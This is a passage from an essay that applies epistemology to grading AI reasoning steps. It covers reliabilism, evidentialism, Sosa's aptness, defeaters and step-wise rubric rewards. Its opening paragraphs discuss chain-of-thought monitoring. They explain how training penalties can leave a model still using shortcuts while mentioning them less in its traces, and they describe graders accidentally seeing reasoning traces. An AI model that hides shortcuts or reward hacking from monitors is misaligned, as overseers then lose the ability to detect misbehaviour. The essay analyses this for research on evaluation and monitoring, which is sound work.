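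Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses a shortcut in 20% of its solutions and mentions it in four out of five of those. Then 84% of traces don't mention a shortcut, and the model used one in 4.8% of these. After training with penalties, the model uses the shortcut in 15% of solutions but mentions it in only one out of ten of those. Now the model used a shortcut in 13.7% of the traces that don't mention one. The model uses the shortcut less often, but a trace that doesn't mention a shortcut is weaker evidence that the model didn't use one.

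This matters most to people who read traces to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says such monitoring could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, but that researchers worry changes in training could undermine it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, calls it ironic that researchers ask developers to keep traces readable just as they realize that traces may have no readable meaning. But a trace can be useful for monitoring without being a complete record. If a model writes that it will cheat and then cheats, the admission is evidence, even though a trace without one proves little.

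In an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI says its practice is to avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. It also disclosed that during some training of recent models, the graders, which are language models that read transcripts and help set the reward, could accidentally see the reasoning traces. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the traces had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by an AI safety organization, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. But OpenAI describes the accidental grading as limited, so the result is weak evidence about training that deliberately rewards every step.

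Process supervision in its usual form rewards every step, so it conflicts with this policy. A developer could instead grade only the finished argument and hide the exploratory trace from graders, or use step labels to evaluate a model without training on them. Neither option makes the trace accurate, since traces in the maze experiments got worse even with no reward on them. A developer who does train on step labels can test the model before and after training by altering the same kinds of step and counting how often the answer changes as it should. If the steps earn higher marks but the answers follow them less often, the training has improved how the steps are written but weakened their connection to the answers.

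## Standards that combine reliability and evidence

Some philosophers require both evidence and reliability, in response to cases like Norman's and Vicki's. Norman's belief comes from a reliable process but rests on no evidence, while Vicki's beliefs fit her evidence but come from an unreliable process. These philosophers were writing about beliefs, so applying their standards to reasoning steps is again an inference.

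### Reliability on the evidence

Juan Comesaña calls his proposal *evidentialist reliabilism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it counts a belief as justified if and only if

- the person has some evidence,
- she bases the belief on that evidence, and
- forming that belief on that evidence is reliable in the actual world.

If the evidence includes other beliefs, those beliefs must be justified too, and the inference from them only has to be conditionally reliable. In the 3:16am interview *The Epistemology of Rational Candy*, Comesaña explains that on this view evidence fits a belief if basing the belief on that evidence is a reliable process. Conee and Feldman had said little about what fit is, so reliability fills a gap in their theory.

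The evidence requirement rules out Norman's belief. It also offers an answer to the generality problem, because the evidence and the conclusion together determine the type of inference. A infers "not ill" from a positive result, a 1% base rate and the test's error rates, and that inference is right 84.6% of the time. Inferences made at the clinic next door don't count toward that figure, because its charts give a different base rate.

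Mathematics is harder for this view because each of its kinds of inference fixes the conclusion. As Conee and Feldman point out, every belief in a mathematical truth then counts as perfectly reliable. Mang and colleagues' model, which worked out that x was −827 and then wrote 73, would pass as long as it based the 73 on something. In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña discusses the related problem that probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. He thinks the problem is serious but sets it aside. A grader of mathematical traces can't set it aside, and would have to define the kind of inference by the procedure used, as Lyons does.

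In the same paper, Comesaña gives up his original view because of a different case. Suppose 80% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. Someone who knows nothing about trees sees such a leaf and, because of its shape, becomes 80% confident that it came from an oak. Her confidence matches the true frequency, but only by luck. She is in much the same position as Norman, since her evidence is a good sign of an oak but she has no idea that it is. Requiring her to see the connection between the shape and oaks doesn't help if she guesses that too. If she needs evidence for the connection, the same question arises about that evidence, much as it did for Achilles and the tortoise.

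He therefore replaces frequency with *evidential probability*, which is how confident it is rational to be on given evidence. This deals with the leaf, but evidential probability already contains the idea of being justified, which reliabilists had hoped to explain in terms of something else, such as how often a process gets things right. Comesaña also comes to think that beliefs formed directly from experience don't rest on evidence, and concludes that the best theory is neither evidentialist nor reliabilist. A grader who followed him would again have to judge support directly, without a success rate to settle the question.

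### Support from a reliable source

Goldman, in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, argues that evidentialists need reliability to explain their own terms. If "evidence" means whatever justifies a belief, using it to define justification is circular. The only non-circular definition he finds treats evidence as a reliable sign of the truth. He makes a similar argument about what it means for a belief to "fit" the evidence. Suppose an expert and a novice birdwatcher see the same bird and both name its species correctly, but the novice is guessing. Feldman says that only the expert is justified, because of her training. Goldman replies that the training matters because it makes her identifications consistently true.

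His *two-component view* requires both that the person's total evidence supports the belief and that a reliable process produced it. Norman's belief fails because his evidence doesn't support it. Turri's second juror has good evidence of guilt, but his belief fails because he judges people by their looks, which is unreliable.

But adding a requirement can only make justification harder to get. The view therefore answers cases in which reliability alone, or evidence alone, seems too little. It doesn't help with cases in which one of them seems unnecessary. Vicki still fails if her own surroundings determine how reliable she is. (Goldman suggests that evidentialists could use the actual world instead, which would let her pass.)

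One of Goldman's own examples, Ichabod, raises the same problem. Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence, has since forgotten all of it, and has found no new evidence either way. Goldman thinks Ichabod is still justified because memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that beliefs that were true when stored are mostly true later. But in the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence has to support the belief at the time in question, and Ichabod no longer has any. Goldman could count Ichabod's stored belief as evidence, since his memory works on it, but then the requirement would be very easy to meet.

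Like Ichabod, an AI agent can lose its evidence for a claim it still relies on. On long tasks, developers often have an agent replace its early working with a short summary. If the summary says that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes but leaves out the calculation, the agent no longer has anything that supports the figure. A grader should look up the deleted calculation before marking a later step that uses it.

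### Right because of competence

Ernest Sosa's *virtue reliabilism* is mainly a theory of knowledge. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, and an epistemic competence, such as good eyesight, is a disposition to reach the truth. Sosa calls a belief *apt* if it is correct because the believer exercised a competence, and he counts apt belief as knowledge. (His earlier term "apt-justified" required only a reliable source, not a true belief.) He compares believing to archery. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is skilful, but the archer's skill isn't why it hits the target.

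Evidentialism and process reliabilism both allow a justified belief to be true by luck. In an example from Lehrer, Nogot gives someone misleading evidence that he owns a Ford, and she concludes that somebody here owns one. She is right, but only because another man, Havit, owns one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa says that her competence explains why she holds the belief but not why it is correct.

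The same thing could happen to the agent that reads a false log entry and infers that a customer table exists. Suppose the update failed but a colleague had created the table by hand. The conclusion follows from the log and is true, but the log has nothing to do with why it is true. Changing the entry to "failed" wouldn't expose this, because the agent would change its conclusion, which confirms only that the conclusion rests on the log.

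Sosa then has to explain what "because of" means. In a well-known case, Henry drives through an area full of convincing barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. His good eyesight seems to explain why he is correct, but many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Pritchard adds a *safety* condition, which requires that the belief couldn't easily have been false, and Henry's belief fails it.

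Process reliabilists also ask what a competence is. If it is a general ability to answer questions on a subject correctly, having it doesn't show that a particular belief was well formed, since even an expert sometimes guesses. If it is tied to the method the person used, it seems to be just a reliable process, and it faces the same generality problem.

A grader could use aptness to separate earned right answers from lucky ones, but not to give A credit when the patient turns out to be ill, because A's belief is then false and a false belief is never apt.

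### When later evidence overturns a step

Alice sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A friend tells her that it is a white vase under red lights. Alice's belief came from reliable eyesight, but she no longer seems justified in holding it, even if the friend is wrong. Philosophers call the friend's remark a *defeater*.

Goldman's 1979 condition handles this case, as it did Jones's childhood memories, because Alice would have given up her belief if she had believed her friend. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lyons and Beddor find a problem with the condition when one defeater defeats another. Suppose the friend then admits that he was joking. Alice could still have believed his first remark and given up her belief, so the condition seems to count her belief as defeated, even though she is now right to trust her eyes.

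On the combined views, a change in a person's evidence can change whether her belief is justified. On the two-component view, the friend's remark removes the support for Alice's belief and his admission restores it. Comesaña's revised conditions adapt Conee and Feldman's rule against selective reading by requiring that the belief stay reliable on any larger body of evidence the person has. In Comesaña's example, someone infers from Fred's grey hair that he is older than 9. If she also knows that Fred has a condition that can turn hair grey early, she can't rely on his hair alone. If she then learns that he goes to college, her belief is justified again, provided she takes account of all three facts.

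John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, and an agent should respond to them differently. Suppose an agent concludes from a log that a table exists. If it lists the tables and doesn't find that one, it has a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think its conclusion is false. If it learns instead that the logging script writes "completed" after every update, whether or not the update succeeded, it has an *undercutting* defeater, a reason to stop relying on the log. The table may still exist, so the agent should suspend judgment and check.

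Neither discovery should change the mark for the original inference, because the agent didn't yet have that evidence. The grader should fail any later step that still assumes the table exists. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures handle such reversals badly, giving a mistaken step a low score for validity and utility even when the model later corrects it. Grading the correction as a separate step would give the model credit for noticing the mistake.

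A conclusion can also lose support without any new evidence, because small chances of error add up over a chain of inferences. If some documents make one claim 90% likely and that claim makes a second 90% likely, the second may be only 81% likely given the documents. Comesaña concludes that inferred claims shouldn't become evidence for further ones. A grader who agrees would check later steps against the original documents as well as against the step before.

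### Whether one evaluator can judge everything

AI researchers also use several criteria, but they seldom combine them into one definition of a good step. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey lists four. Groundedness concerns the premises, validity and coherence concern how a step relates to earlier ones, and utility concerns the answer. A step can fail one without failing the others. Suppose a step gives Einstein's year of death as 1965 instead of 1955. If the question includes the correct year, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, the step is invalid.

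Lee and Hockenmaier looked at published results to see whether an evaluator that is good at judging one criterion is also good at judging another:

| Criteria | Source of the scores | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness and validity | REVEAL, on commonsense questions | Weak |
| Validity and coherence | PRMBench, on mathematics | Strong |
| Validity and utility | ProcessBench, and choosing the best of several solutions | Weaker than validity and coherence (R² = 0.69) |

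One evaluator tested on REVEAL was a *cross-encoder*, a model that processes two texts together and predicts whether one supports the other. It did well on groundedness, but on validity it scored more than 10 points below language models acting as judges. On PRMBench, validity meant detecting that two steps contradict each other, and coherence meant detecting that a necessary premise is missing.

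The R² of 0.69 means that one score accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other. But these comparisons are between evaluators, not steps. A more capable model will probably be better at both tasks, so the scores can rise together even if many valid steps are useless. Comparing evaluators built from the same base model gives better evidence. Those trained on utility labels were significantly worse at judging validity than those trained on validity labels. The best results came from training on examples that scored well on both validity and utility.

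So a reward model trained on sampled continuations may not be able to find faulty reasoning. Outside mathematics, an evaluator trained to judge only the process or only the outcome is likely to be even worse at judging the other, since Uesato and colleagues expect good processes and good outcomes to coincide less often there.

### Rubrics for single steps

Earlier methods that used rubrics, like Mang and colleagues', gave one score to a whole solution and rewarded every step equally. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, show how much this misses. They had a language model judge each step of 1,000 solutions by another model, Qwen3-8B. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with right answers, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with wrong answers. Half of the solutions with right answers, 194 of 388, had at least one faulty step.

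The judge had instructions to assume that the earlier steps were correct, so the 49.9% includes steps that reason properly from an earlier mistake, whether the model's or someone else's, like A's calculation from a misread base rate. The judge also saw the correct answer, which may have made it more lenient or stricter. It found no mistakes in 18 solutions with wrong answers, so it presumably missed some, unless those solutions were unfinished.

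To write the rubrics, Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times and compare its right and wrong solutions. One problem gives $x+1/y=3$ and $y+1/x=4$ and asks for $xy+1/(xy)$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy+2+1/(xy)=12$, so the answer is 10. Its rubric has three items for standard steps, such as expanding the product correctly, one for the common mistake of leaving out the 2, and one for an elegant method.

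During training, a judge decides which items a solution meets and which step each item belongs to. The standard items share 0.8 points, so each is worth about 0.27 here, and the mistake deducts 1 point. The program then calculates how many standard deviations each step's mark is from the average for the same step number across several attempts at the problem. It adds this result to a similar score for the final answer.

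Suppose that in eight attempts, step 2 expands the product correctly six times and leaves out the 2 twice, and that no other item applies to it. Suppose also that four attempts reach the right answer, one of them despite leaving out the 2. Step 2 then gets these scores, where a positive score makes the model more likely to write it again:

| Step 2 | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expands correctly | +1.58 | −0.42 |
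| Leaves out the 2 | −0.73 | −2.73 |

In this example, the method penalizes a faulty step even when the answer is right. It still penalizes a sound step when the answer is wrong, though much less than a faulty one.

Qwen3-8B averaged 72.53% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems with step-wise rubrics, 68.96% when the rubric marks applied to whole solutions, and 67.26% with the strongest method that rewarded only answers. A larger model averaged 75.81%, 73.06% and 72.31%, respectively.

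The evidence of better reasoning is weaker. On 30 competition problems, the step-wise model gave 14 right answers, and the judge accepted every step in all of them. The model trained on whole-solution marks gave 12 right answers out of 29, and the judge accepted every step in 10 of them. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In a larger test of 960 attempts at the same problems, the share that got stuck repeating or re-checking work fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

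These rubrics mix several standards. The items for common mistakes resemble Goldman's list of bad processes, since GPT-5 drew them partly from failed solutions. The items for standard steps measure progress along a known route, so a valid but unusual solution may earn less. Matching items to steps is also error-prone. People agreed with the judge on whether a solution met an item 89.3% of the time, but on which step the item belonged to only 80.7% of the time. Comparing attempts by step number is difficult too, because step 2 in one attempt may cover the same reasoning as steps 2 and 3 in another.

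### Five steps under each standard

The five steps below test all these standards. The Comesaña column refers to his original evidentialist reliabilism, the Goldman column to the two-component view, and the Sosa column to aptness.

| Step | Reliabilist | Internalist | Value | Comesaña | Goldman | Sosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound inference, false conclusion:** A writes "not ill" and the patient is ill | Pass | Pass | Low | Pass | Pass | Fail |
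| **Lucky fallacy:** B writes "ill" about the same patient | Fail | Fail | High | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Sound inference from a false source:** the agent trusts a log that is usually wrong, and there is no table | Fail | Pass | Low | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| **Unexplained but reliable leap:** a model that is right 95% of the time goes from symptoms to the correct disease without giving a reason | Pass | Fail | High | Pass | Fail | Pass |
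| **Valid but useless step:** 4 + 5 = 9, when the aim is to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7 | Pass | Pass | Zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A's inference fails only the standards that depend on the outcome. Sosa's view requires a true conclusion, and value depends on reaching the right answer. B's fallacy has a high value because B reaches the right answer, but it still fails on Sosa's view because B is correct by luck.

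Reliabilists and internalists still disagree about the agent's inference from the log. Goldman's view agrees with the reliabilists if it uses this server's success rate. Comesaña's view agrees with the internalists. The log entry looks the same on every server, so the relevant kind of inference includes inferences from logs on all servers, and most of those logs are accurate.

A reliabilist would pass the unexplained diagnosis because of the model's track record, while an internalist would fail it because nothing in the trace connects the symptoms to the disease. The diagnosis passes on Comesaña's original view because the symptoms are evidence and the inference is reliable, but he now treats a very similar case as a counterexample to that view. It fails on Goldman's view as support is usually understood, but would pass if any reliable sign counts as evidence. It passes on Sosa's view if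 the model's success comes from a real ability to diagnose.

The step 4 + 5 = 9 is correct arithmetic. Value is the only standard that counts against it, because the others don't measure whether a step is worth taking.

### What an average hides

Suppose a developer gives each step one point for a true conclusion, one for support, one for reliability and one for usefulness, and averages them:

| Step | True | Supported | Reliable | Useful | Average |
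|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's sound inference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B's lucky fallacy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Inference from the false log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unexplained diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Every step has a different set of marks, but A and B get the same average although one reasoned well and the other badly. The unexplained diagnosis and the useless sum also tie, at 0.75. The developer might want a reason for the diagnosis and a better choice of numbers in the game, but she can't tell from the average which problem she has. The inference from the log gets the lowest average, although its only fault is its source.

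Giving more weight to support and reliability would put A ahead of B. But in any weighted average, a high mark for usefulness can still make up for a low mark for support. The two-component view doesn't allow this, because a belief has to meet both conditions. A developer could apply the same rule by using the lower of the two marks as the score. A step with 95% for reliability and 5% for support would then get 5% instead of the average of 50%, though the score still wouldn't show which mark was low.

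Training eventually needs one number for each step, so some merging is unavoidable. It may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Xie and colleagues merged the rubric marks with the reward for right answers before comparing attempts, average accuracy fell from 72.53% to 72.06%. They tested this on mathematics, where sound steps and right answers usually go together. The marks conflict more often in a clinic or on a faulty server, so merging them could do more harm there. A developer can still store the separate marks alongside the reward and use them to decide whether a model needs better sources, better arguments or better choices about what to try.
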